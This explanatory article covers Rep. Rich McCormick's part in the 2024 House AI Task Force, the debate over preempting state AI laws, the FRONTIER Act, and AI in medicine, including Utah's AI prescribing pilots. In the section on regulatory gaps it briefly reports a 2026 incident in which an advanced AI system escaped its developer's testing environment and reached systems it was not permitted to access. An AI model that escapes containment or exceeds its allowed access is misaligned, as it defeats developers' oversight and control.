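# Rich McCormick and the House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

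## McCormick's place on the task force and what is known of his part

Rich McCormick is a Republican member of the US House of Representatives from Georgia, an emergency physician and a former Marine Corps helicopter pilot. In 2024 he served on the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats that spent most of that year studying what Congress should do about AI. The task force published its report on 17 December 2024. McCormick has since spoken in public about state AI laws and about competition with China, and he chairs a House subcommittee that oversees federal science agencies. How much he contributed to the report itself is much harder to establish. (Dave McCormick, the Republican senator from Pennsylvania who also speaks often about AI, is a different person.)

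### A task force with no power over bills

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Each appointed twelve members to represent the committees that oversee parts of AI policy, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Obernolte holds a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, and Lieu called himself "a recovering Computer Science major" in the launch announcement.

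The two party leaders asked for a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, developed in consultation with the committees. They agreed that the United States should stay ahead in AI, but their language on rules differed slightly. Johnson wanted Congress to consider "what guardrails may be needed", while Jeffries wrote that "certain guardrails must be put in place". The report had to leave room for either view so that both men's appointees could sign it.

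GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* explained at the time that the task force would write a report with broad recommendations, not legislation. Unlike a standing committee of the House, it could not take up a bill, amend it or vote to send it to the full chamber. Anything its members agreed on would become law only if a committee acted on it, House leaders scheduled a vote, and the Senate and the president agreed.

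Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, looked back on its work in a May 2025 webinar covered by Nextgov/FCW's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025). Beyer said all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific bills. Some got through their committees in the 2023–2024 Congress, but none reached a vote of the full House, "for strange but real reasons", he said. By the time of the webinar, members had reintroduced all of them, but no committee had taken one up. Beyer added that Republicans and Democrats were both encouraging Johnson to create a second task force, though nobody could tell whether he would.

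### How the members worked and what they produced

The 24 members came from twenty committees, according to *Rep. Foushee and Members of the Bipartisan House Task Force* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). Over the year they held hearings and roundtables and heard from more than one hundred experts, including business leaders, government officials, engineers, academics and legal scholars. Interest groups also approached members directly. The American College of Radiology (2024), a professional body for radiologists, met with congressional offices and submitted comments in May.

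The task force's final report is 273 pages long, as Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) note in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*. It contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Some chapters cover sectors of the economy, namely agriculture, healthcare, financial services and small business. Others cover legal or technical questions that cut across sectors, such as data privacy, intellectual property, the authenticity of online content, and preemption (federal law overriding state law on the same subject). There are also chapters on national security, the government's own use of AI, research and technical standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, energy use and data centers, and open and closed AI systems. The task force generally preferred to leave AI rules to the agencies that already oversee each field and to legislate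 in small steps.

The report is nonbinding. The American College of Radiology described it as meant to inform the priorities of the next Congress, which convened less than three weeks after the release. The task force's members called it "not the final word on AI" and named issues they had not fully explored, including international cooperation, supply chains, antitrust, critical infrastructure, environmental impact and law enforcement, according to Claims Journal's *US House Task Force Releases 'Blueprint' for Federal AI Responsibility*. In a statement on the report's delivery, published in the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, Lieu wrote that "we don't know what we don't know" with hardware and software changing so fast.

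### McCormick's career and committees

McCormick served in the Marine Corps and the Navy between 1990 and 2017. As a Marine he flew the CH-53E Super Stallion, a heavy transport helicopter. He then earned a medical degree from Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta in 2010 and became an officer in the Navy's Medical Corps, where he reached the rank of commander. He headed emergency medicine in Kandahar, Afghanistan, according to his office's *Media* page. He entered the House in January 2023 and was in his first term when he joined the task force.

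His committee seats at that time covered defense, diplomacy and science. His office, in *Congressman McCormick Assigned House Armed Services, Foreign Affairs, and Science Committees* (2023), called the combination a rare distinction for a freshman. McCormick did not mention AI in the release. He linked the Armed Services seat to his years as a Marine and a Navy doctor. On the Science seat, he wrote that it was vital for America to dominate "the world stage in technology and research".

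McCormick's seat on the Science Committee is the most likely reason he was chosen for the task force. Seven of the task force's 24 members appear on the December 2023 roster of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2023). Three of the seven also sat on its Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee, with Obernolte as chairman, Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, as senior minority member, and McCormick as one of the other Republicans. He therefore already worked with the man who would lead the task force. However, neither party leader explained individual choices, and the stated criteria, mainly committee seats along with expertise in AI, were broad enough that his other two committees could have counted as much.

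In February 2025, Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the full Science Committee, appointed McCormick chairman of its Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee, a post Obernolte previously held. In the announcement, *Congressman McCormick Appointed Chairman of Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee* (2025), McCormick said he looked forward to working with NASA, the National Science Foundation, the White House science office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose work includes developing technical standards for AI. As chairman, he can call hearings and, with Babin, put formal questions to agencies, which the task force could not do. He was still chairman in September 2026, when he led a hearing on biotechnology and the oversight of high-risk biological research.

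In April 2026 McCormick gained another seat that touches on AI when he joined the House Oversight Committee and its subcommittee on cybersecurity, information technology and government innovation, according to his office's announcement, *Congressman McCormick Appointed to Serve on The House Oversight Committee* (2026). *Rep. McCormick (R-GA)*, a short profile by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, also lists him on the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees and describes him as a former member of the task force.

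### Who wrote what

No known source credits McCormick with a chapter, a finding or a recommendation. The two party leaders' offices published the full list of members twice, at the launch of the task force and at the delivery of its report. Both lists give only McCormick's name and district, as they do for the other 21 members who were not leading the group. The announcements quote only Johnson, Jeffries, Obernolte and Lieu.

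There is also no known statement from McCormick's office on his appointment in February 2024 or on the report in December. The lack of a press release does not show that he had no opinion or did no work, because members of Congress also talk to local radio, write newsletters and post on social media. The *Press Releases* his office issued from the end of January to the end of April 2025 cover a bill on economic espionage, medical payments for veterans and service members, a new reservoir and a student art competition, and none is about the report. The announcement of his chairmanship, in which Babin praised him as a veteran and a physician, also leaves out the task force, although it was an obvious place to mention a year of work on AI.

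Those two careers are the usual reason for supposing that McCormick contributed to the chapters on healthcare and national security. On his office's *Issues* page, he writes that healthcare is "a topic close to my heart" because he has watched the system fail patients in the emergency room, and he attributes his commitment to defense to more than twenty years of military service. He had also backed the CLOUD AI Act, a 2023 bill on foreign access to advanced chips. He probably took an interest in the task force's recommendations on both subjects.

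McCormick's interest in healthcare and national security does not establish that he wrote the report's material on them. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, also served on the task force and are physicians too. Dunn, unlike McCormick, sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles a large share of the House's health legislation. If the task force's consultation with committees shaped the healthcare chapter, McCormick's committee seats gave him little formal say in it beyond military medicine. His seats on Armed Services and Foreign Affairs were more relevant to national security. But Lieu had served in the Air Force and Scott Franklin of Florida had been a naval aviator, so their backgrounds are as good a reason to credit them with that material as McCormick's is to credit him.

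Members also probably wrote little of the text themselves. In his December statement, Lieu thanked the staff for their work "running the Task Force and creating our report". He said its substance came from conversations with experts, research, and analysis among the members. A report made that way has few identifiable individual authors, so it is not unusual that McCormick's part in it isn't visible. Sometimes there is evidence that a member influenced such a report, by pressing for a topic or having a bill that the task force took up.

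Two Democrats left a public record of the priorities they championed. On the day the report was released, Foushee said in a statement that she was "proud to champion several key priorities outlined in this report". She named broader participation in AI research and education, the protection of civil rights and liberties, and attention to the energy and environmental costs of AI. Her office then matched these priorities to particular passages, such as the civil rights chapter's recommendation that humans stay involved to catch flaws in AI systems.

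Her claim deserves some caution, because championing a priority may mean anything from drafting a passage to speaking up for it at a roundtable. The last item on her office's list of priorities she championed names all 15 chapters of the report. She also singled out environmental impact, which is one of the issues the task force admitted it had not fully explored. Still, her statement shows what she wanted from the report and where she believed she had got it.

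Beyer's link to the report is firmer because it involves a bill. The report recommends writing into law the National AI Research Resource, a program to give researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and AI models that they could not otherwise afford. Beyer was already a leading sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, which would do this, and he pointed out the match in a statement reproduced in Graham's *House Task Force on AI releases 273-page report of policy recommendations*. He also welcomed the section on civil rights, though his tone did not suggest that he had shaped it. He was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning while he served. None of this proves that the recommendation was his idea, since Obernolte also sponsors the bill, but it does connect him to a specific passage, and no comparable connection has come to light for McCormick.

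Members of both parties publicized their appointments, so party does not explain the difference. When the task force began, Beyer announced his appointment in a statement that the Falls Church News-Press ran as *Beyer Appointed To Bipartisan Task Force On Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained about "how outdated our laws are" in her office's release, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Named to Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican with no more of a leading role than McCormick, called AI "a key driver of future economic growth" in a statement carried by Rocktown Now. Perhaps McCormick's office had other priorities in those weeks. An appointment to a study group with no legislative power is easy to pass over, and many members' offices may have done the same.

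On 21 May 2025, after the task force had finished and less than a week before Beyer's webinar aired, McCormick spoke at an event held by the same publisher, GovExec, and defended a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Route Fifty's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regs aims to level the playing field* (2025) identified him as a former member of the task force. In the remarks it reports, he discusses the proposal and the difficulty of writing good AI laws, but does not claim to have written any part of the task force's report. The most specific evidence on record of his position inside the task force is therefore still his colleague Beyer's statement, made five months after the report came out, that every member endorsed the 14 bills.

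## Regulating AI sector by sector, and the dispute over state laws

The task force preferred to rely on existing agencies and take small steps, mainly in making federal rules. It recommended only a study of state AI laws. Five months after the report came out, McCormick was defending a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI regulations for a decade. The bill went well beyond anything in the report's chapter on the subject.

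### The task force's case for small steps

Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) lists seven principles that guide the recommendations: lawmakers should identify whether an AI issue is new, promote innovation, protect against risks and harms, equip government with AI, keep a sector-specific regulatory structure, proceed incrementally, and keep humans at the center of AI policy.

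Whether Congress needs to act at all can depend on whether an issue is new. If a bank's AI system turns down loan applicants because of their race, regulators can pursue the bank under lending discrimination laws that are decades old, whether a person or a program made the decision. But older laws may not cover a convincing fake video of a private citizen, so Congress may have good reason to write a new law.

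Sector-specific regulation follows from the same reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical devices, including some software, and financial regulators already examine banks. Their staff know which errors are dangerous in their field. At the press conference for the report's release, Obernolte and other members said they preferred regulation by sector to universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes, such as a single AI agency whose permission developers would need.

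Obernolte argued that Congress should go slowly because nobody knew enough to do otherwise. He said it would be foolish to pass "one big bill next month" and consider the job done, so the members had divided the work into "bite-sized pieces". The report called for "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, and the members did not think Congress could settle AI policy in a single year.

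Business groups were pleased with the report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) noted how closely the findings matched the lobby group's own call for sector-specific rules based on risk. Companies presumably prefer regulators they already know to a new one with powers over every use of AI.

### Gaps between the agencies

Sector rules work best when an AI system has one job. A general-purpose model, the kind behind today's chatbots, can answer medical questions, draft loan letters and write computer code. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate a product sold for diagnosing disease, but neither it nor the regulators of banking and farming generally supervise how a developer trains and tests the underlying model. If the model has a serious flaw, many of the companies that build on it may inherit it, and each agency will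 see only the effects in its own field. Some harms, such as a model breaking into computer systems on its own, do not belong to any one sector.

Obernolte replied at the press conference that AI is "already largely regulated" in the United States. Americans fear that it isn't, he said, but "that is absolutely not true", Insurance Journal reported. The members wanted lawmakers to check whether existing law addresses a concern before adding a duplicate mandate. An incremental approach also lets Congress fill a gap once someone finds it.

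That is a good answer for discrimination or fraud, which are illegal whatever tool people use. It is less convincing for developers of general-purpose models, because many of the relevant laws apply only once someone sells or uses a product for a particular purpose.

Obernolte has since moved some way toward the critics. In July 2026 he introduced a bill that sets duties for developers of the most advanced models, whatever sector their customers work in. One of his cosponsors, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, justified it with an incident from the same week, in which an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to access. An agency that oversees medicine or finance would have had little reason to investigate the incident. Still, the bill is not necessarily a reversal for Obernolte, since the task force advised adding targeted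 laws as problems became clear.

An incremental approach also helps only if Congress acts, and the 14 bills the members had endorsed stalled. In his May 2025 webinar, Beyer called the report "a great running start" and blamed the lack of progress since its release on other business, including a stopgap spending law and President Donald Trump's large budget bill, Nextgov/FCW reported.

### What the report recommends on state laws

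Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Congress can also bar states from regulating an entire subject. The report's chapter on preemption describes this power as a tool that Congress could use for various purposes, but one that raises complex legal and policy issues.

Congress can preempt state AI laws in whole or in part. It can set a floor, which leaves states free to adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also override state law on one aspect of AI and leave the rest alone. A law that blocks state rules on "artificial intelligence" could cover anything from a chatbot to an ordinary scoring formula, depending on how Congress defines the term.

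The chapter's one recommendation is that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws that already apply to AI in different sectors. Lawfare included the proposed study in its February 2025 summary of the report. The task force did not ask Congress either to block state AI laws or to leave them alone. The two parties probably could not have agreed on the report without that neutrality. A member could later take either side without contradicting the report, although anyone who wanted to act at once would be skipping the study.

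### McCormick's defense of the moratorium

In spring 2025 House Republicans put the moratorium into the budget bill that Trump wanted. McCormick defended it on the evening of 21 May, and the House passed the bill early the next morning.

He argued that a company might build something very good in its home state, then find that the rules change at every border when it tries to sell elsewhere. He called this "cross-contamination of law" and predicted that such a company would be stuck in "regulatory purgatory" and fail, according to Route Fifty. He was especially concerned about small firms, and wanted everyone to have an equal opportunity to turn "mom-and-pop shops into billion-dollar industries".

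This argument has some merit. Working out what fifty legislatures require costs a company with ten employees nearly as much as one with ten thousand, so the small company spends a far larger share of its budget on it. But in his reported remarks, McCormick did not name a business that state AI laws had harmed or estimate the cost. The moratorium would also have protected the largest developers, which can easily afford lawyers. A narrower law could have exempted small companies and left states free to regulate the big ones.

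McCormick said the country would have to settle on national guardrails for AI, and he expected them to "evolve over time" because there are things nobody has thought of yet. This is close to the task force's incremental approach, which he may have had in mind, but he did not mention the report, its principles or its proposed study in his reported remarks.

McCormick also talked about how hard it is to write AI laws well, in a discussion of the Take It Down Act, a new federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Such a law has to protect victims and respect constitutional rights. "A lot of that stuff is subjective," McCormick said, and he wondered how Congress could write laws that a judge or jury would interpret appropriately. The difficulty is real, but it weakens his case for the moratorium, because if good federal rules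 take years to write, the states would have to wait that long to regulate AI themselves.

### The case for leaving states free to act

More than 140 consumer protection groups wrote to House leaders asking them to reject the moratorium. They argued that harms from AI systems are well documented, even though the public knows little about the way many of them work, and that states were already responding. Many state laws aim to prevent discrimination by algorithms or to give people recourse when an automated system harms them.

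The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, sorted state laws into several areas, including harms from generative AI, and assessed how likely the moratorium was to void each kind. The group concluded that the wording was broad enough to void a wide range of state laws and that, because Congress was offering nothing in their place, the result would be a "regulatory vacuum". The group opposed the moratorium, and its estimates concerned language that no court had interpreted.

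Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals was less certain about its reach. He thought it would block laws like Colorado's, which targets high-risk AI systems, along with common proposals on employment and on the development of foundation models, the large models that other products build on. He found it harder to predict the effect on states' rules for their own use of AI. Laws on privacy, cybersecurity and biometrics might also have been in doubt. Courts could have taken years to settle such questions, leaving small companies uncertain in the meantime.

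Some of the strongest opposition came from McCormick's own party. In late June 2025, 17 Republican governors wrote that they could not support a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens. They argued that states should remain "the laboratories of democracy". On this view, differences between states are useful because one state can try a rule and others can copy it or learn from its mistakes. McCormick mostly saw drawbacks in having rules that differed from state to state.

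Greg Murphy, a North Carolina Republican, had made a similar case about medicine in 2023. Murphy was then the only practicing surgeon in Congress and a co-chair of the Republican doctors' caucus. He believed AI could transform healthcare but opposed a single set of national rules. The federal government "does not know the difference between Montana and New Jersey", he said, and people who do should have control. Gizmodo's *Congress's Lone Surgeon Wants States to Regulate AI* described some state measures. A California bill would have stopped health insurers from using AI to discriminate against patients, and an Illinois bill covered algorithms used in diagnosis. Georgia, McCormick's home state, already had a law on the use of AI in eye exams.

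Murphy and McCormick are both Republican physicians, but they came to nearly opposite conclusions about who should write the rules. Part of the difference may be that Murphy was talking about patient care, where local conditions vary and states already license doctors, while McCormick was talking about software that companies sell nationwide. Murphy also spoke well over a year before the moratorium existed, so he was not commenting on it.

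His example nevertheless shows a problem with supporting both sector-specific regulation and the moratorium, because in some sectors the existing regulators are state officials. States license physicians and supervise most insurance. The moratorium would have let them apply general laws but limited their ability to enforce rules written for AI. State rules can also permit uses of AI, as Utah's pilots of AI prescribing show.

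### The Senate vote and the question of timing

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, an effort led by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because a senator could dislike this version of the moratorium and still favor a federal ban on state AI laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributed the result partly to how the drafters had shaped the provision to fit reconciliation, the special Senate procedure for budget bills.

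Asked at another GovExec event that month whether he would keep pushing for the moratorium, McCormick answered "100%". Route Fifty's *Congress’ AI moratorium isn’t dead yet, Rep. McCormick says* reports that he again described the burden on companies, saying a developer would need "an entire department" to handle 50 states' regulations. He added that AI "has to advance" through competition and that Congress should avoid the unintended consequences of legislation. He did not apply that warning to the moratorium, which was also legislation and would have lasted ten years.

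McCormick expected national guardrails, and many critics of the moratorium on state AI laws would accept some. They disagree about whether Congress should bar states from acting before federal rules exist. McCormick would stop the states first and work out the guardrails afterward. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the moratorium came without any federal replacement.

The better order depends largely on how fast Congress moves. If it passed a good law within a year or two, a pause would spare companies the cost of obeying state rules that were about to disappear. If it took most of the decade, people harmed by AI would have only general laws to rely on until then. The fate of the 14 endorsed bills suggests that a long wait is more likely. A moratorium could lengthen that wait, because companies facing many state laws have a strong reason to ask Congress for a single federal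 one, and would lose much of that reason if the state laws were gone.

### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, promised to bring back the moratorium on state AI laws and included it in a legislative framework he released in September 2025. He paired it with the SANDBOX Act, which would let the government suspend federal rules that AI companies identify as obstacles to their work.

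In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so it did not achieve what the moratorium would have, but it did intensify the political dispute. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) called the order "blatant industry capture" and urged officials in states with AI laws to campaign against it.

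The next major proposal came on 4 June 2026, when Obernolte, the task force's former chair, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would write existing AI programs into law and preempt state AI laws for three years. Obernolte had warned in 2024 against passing one big bill, but this draft was 269 pages long. Its preemption period was much shorter than the moratorium's ten years, and it included a federal framework, which the moratorium had lacked.

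Seven weeks later, the sponsors turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, and its requirements increase with company size. The requirements include published descriptions of each model, plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

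The largest developers would also face continuing assessments by licensed, independent verification organizations, which would check whether a company's plans adequately reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could order its developer to suspend or restrict it. Because the bill would license the verification organizations but not the developers, it differs somewhat from the licensing regimes that task force members had rejected in 2024.

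Its preemption clause is much narrower than the moratorium. States could not add their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which the federal rules would cover. They would keep their authority over matters such as consumer protection and the safety of minors, according to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service. Federal duties would replace the state ones, which answers much of the objection about a regulatory vacuum. Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted more in its response, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

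The bill deals with only part of McCormick's complaint. Scott Franklin, a sponsor who served with McCormick on the task force, said it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves startups alone. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Franklin also presented it as a way to avoid one-size-fits-all mandates. A small company would therefore be exempt from the new federal duties, but if it sold an AI product to consumers in fifty states, it could still face fifty sets of consumer protection rules, the situation McCormick wanted to end.

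McCormick is not a sponsor of HB9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats, with Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin on the Republican side. The June draft had no formal cosponsors because nobody had introduced it as a bill. McCormick has made no known public comment on either proposal. For the week after the draft appeared, Capitol Releases' *Richard McCormick* lists releases from his office on the defense bill, fraud in Minnesota and a men's health conference. In November 2026 his office publicized an op-ed, but nothing in the notice connects it with AI.

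McCormick's known work on AI in 2026 concerned infrastructure. In February he gave opening remarks at a Science Committee hearing on how to build more data centers, according to his office. He may support the FRONTIER Act, oppose it as too narrow, or have left the subject to Obernolte.

McCormick could still have to take a position on the bill, because House leaders sent it to the Science Committee, where he sits, as well as the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September 2026 neither committee had acted on it. It was competing with dozens of other AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

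## AI in medicine

In medicine, the task force could rely on existing regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration. Medicare is also influential because private insurers often copy its payment rules. The healthcare chapter of the task force's report contains two key findings and five recommendations, most of them general.

### The healthcare chapter

The first finding is that AI could reduce paperwork and speed up drug development and diagnosis. The risks of these uses differ. If a program drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded visit, the doctor will probably catch a mistake before signing them. But a doctor may never look again at a scan that software has passed as normal.

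The second finding is that medicine lacks uniform standards for data and algorithms, which makes it hard for systems to work together. One hospital may store a kidney test as a coded number, while another keeps it in a scanned letter. A person can read both, but a program designed to read the number may treat the scanned result as missing and suggest a drug that the patient's kidneys cannot clear. Poor data exchange also affects development, because a company that cannot combine records from many hospitals has to build its tools with the few it can get.

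The task force recommended encouraging practices that make medical AI safe, transparent and effective. The American College of Radiology listed this recommendation first in its summary for members. Transparency matters because a hospital can't judge a tool without knowing how it works and which patients the developer tested it on. The task force also wanted continued support for research on AI in health.

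Another recommendation is to offer incentives and guidance for managing AI's risks in the varied conditions where people use it, to protect privacy and security and to prevent worse results for some groups of patients. A program trained mainly on photographs of light skin will make more mistakes with rashes on dark skin, and a good average score can hide those mistakes. The choice of what to measure can also cause bias. If a developer uses past medical spending to estimate how sick people are, the program will underestimate the illness of patients who could not afford care.

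In its remaining two recommendations, the task force asked Congress to support standards for deciding who is liable when AI contributes to harm, and to support suitable ways of paying for AI without stifling innovation.

### An emergency scan, from approval to payment

When a patient arrives at an emergency room unable to move one arm, the hospital may scan the arteries of his brain. If a program detects a blockage in a large artery, it sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone, perhaps before a radiologist has opened the scan. Brain tissue dies quickly without blood, so a few minutes can matter a great deal.

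In February 2018, the FDA authorized one such program, made by Viz.ai, through the De Novo pathway for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The company submitted a study comparing the program with two neuroradiologists on 300 scans, along with evidence that its alerts reached specialists sooner. Later developers could take a shorter route, 510(k) clearance, by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither route usually requires a large trial showing that the device improves patients' health.

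The FDA authorized Viz.ai's program for a specific use, alerting specialists, and warned doctors not to rely on it alone for a diagnosis. Because developers update software often, the agency also lets them submit a plan for future changes. If the FDA accepts the plan, developers can make those changes without filing a new application each time.

The program may be less accurate in a hospital whose scanners and patients differ from those in the study. If a small hospital transfers a patient to a stroke center whose computers cannot read the hospital's files, the specialist may also receive the alert without the patient's list of medicines. A blood thinner on that list could change the treatment.

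If the program misses the blockage, no alert goes out. The radiologist may read the scan an hour later in the ordinary queue, and the patient may never regain the use of his arm. He may have to sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. A malpractice case depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonable colleague would have, but the profession is still working out what is reasonable with AI. A radiologist may be negligent for accepting a wrong result or for overriding a correct one. The hospital could be at fault for setting up the program badly. The developer can point to the warning against relying on the program alone, and courts have not settled how far product liability law applies to software.

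Payment determines whether many hospitals buy the program. Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based largely on the diagnosis, so software is an extra cost that the hospital must recover elsewhere. In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per use of Viz.ai's program under a temporary scheme for new technology. Extra payments can help a useful tool spread quickly, but they also give hospitals a reason to run the software on patients who don't need it. Without them, hospitals may not buy a tool that helps patients but saves no money. The task force did not offer a formula for balancing these risks.

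### What McCormick and Bera have said

McCormick has said little in public about AI in medicine. In October 2024, while he was serving on the task force, the magazine ACEP Now interviewed him and two other candidates for *Meet the Emergency Physicians Running for Congress* (Dark, Schneid and Stanton, 2024). Asked whether AI would make medicine better or worse, he said, "It has the potential to do both," and that he hoped it would be better, an answer compatible with almost any policy. His office also lists a video of his remarks at an American Medical Association conference, dated 13 February 2025, but its title does not mention AI and no transcript is known.

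Ami Bera, the California Democrat and fellow physician, left a fuller record. He named health as his focus on the task force and, as Lawfare noted, sent healthcare organizations his own request for information. Before the members agreed on their recommendations, the replies let him hear from people who would have to use the tools or live under the rules.

In an interview for the Washington Examiner's *Will AI destroy or enhance healthcare?* (2026), Bera said that an AI program could search the medical literature and suggest a test the doctor had not thought of, which would lead to faster diagnosis and less unnecessary testing. He also imagined a cancer registry that tracks genetic changes in tumors, so that researchers could predict the course of a disease and work out where it began.

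Such a registry would depend on the data sharing that the task force found lacking. Bera said developers would have to comply with health privacy law and remove patients' identities, but he also said that "the more data you give to AI, the more it learns". That is true only up to a point, because a million records from well-insured patients would still contain little information about people who rarely see a doctor.

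In Bera's example, the doctor still decides whether to order a suggested test. Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican and anesthesiologist, told the Washington Examiner that AI could be doing "most of" medical diagnosis within ten years. The American Medical Association announced new policies in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, under which AI should assist doctors but not make decisions autonomously.

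### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of AI Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office began its medical pilots with prescription refills, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The company Doctronic runs the best-known refill pilot. Its AI can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, called the pilot a "measured step" and noted that a shortage of doctors and the cost of seeing one can make renewals hard to get.

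Utah's medical board disagreed, and in a letter on 20 April 2026 it strongly recommended suspending the pilot, which had been operating since January, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce acknowledged in its reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

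Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the AI office in May that renewing a prescription is not a low-risk administrative task. A doctor may need to notice that a blood test is overdue, that the patient has developed side effects, or that another physician has added a drug that interacts with the old one. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle addressed part of this in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, saying the system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. A busy doctor may not always do that. But the check can miss interactions if the system's list of medicines is incomplete, and it will not reveal a side effect that the patient doesn't mention.

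Whether the pilot is safer than ordinary care depends on the care a patient would otherwise get. The AI may be worse than a doctor who reviews the chart carefully, but it may well be better than running out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment.

The state has since tightened the pilot. Originally, Doctronic could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs its own 250, and the state must still approve the change. The separate counts matter because a good record with cholesterol drugs is poor evidence about antidepressants. Doctronic's list also no longer includes flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, or butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

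Refills still begin with a doctor's decision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state went further and approved a pilot in which AI issues the initial prescription. The company, Nolla Health, charges $4.99 a month to treat mild to moderate acne. Patients provide their health history and photographs of their face, and the AI analyzes the images and recommends a treatment.

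The AI may choose only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. Patients can also ask to speak to a doctor at any hour without paying extra. The Utah Office of AI Policy says the scope is narrow because it is less willing to allow tests where a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo.

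Physicians supervise the AI less closely at each stage. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said that for the first 100 patients, physicians review each recommendation before it reaches a pharmacy, and for roughly the next 500 they review it afterward. The state describes a stricter first stage, in which two physicians must approve every prescription. To leave that stage, a company must show that the AI and the doctors agreed at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and that the AI always stopped when a patient fell outside the limits. In the last stage, physicians check at least a tenth of cases each month.

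A hundred patients is a small sample for finding rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous error with one patient in 200, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That helps, but those tests cannot show how real patients will describe their symptoms or follow instructions. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure, because the AI can agree with a doctor who is wrong.

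Utah has dealt with liability more directly than the task force did. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, patients keep their right to sue for malpractice, and companies must carry insurance against harm the AI causes. In the later stages, however, the named physician may never have seen the prescription, so it is less clear what a reasonable physician in that position should have done. The agreements relax only state rules, and the FDA keeps its authority over the software.

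### Denials by insurers

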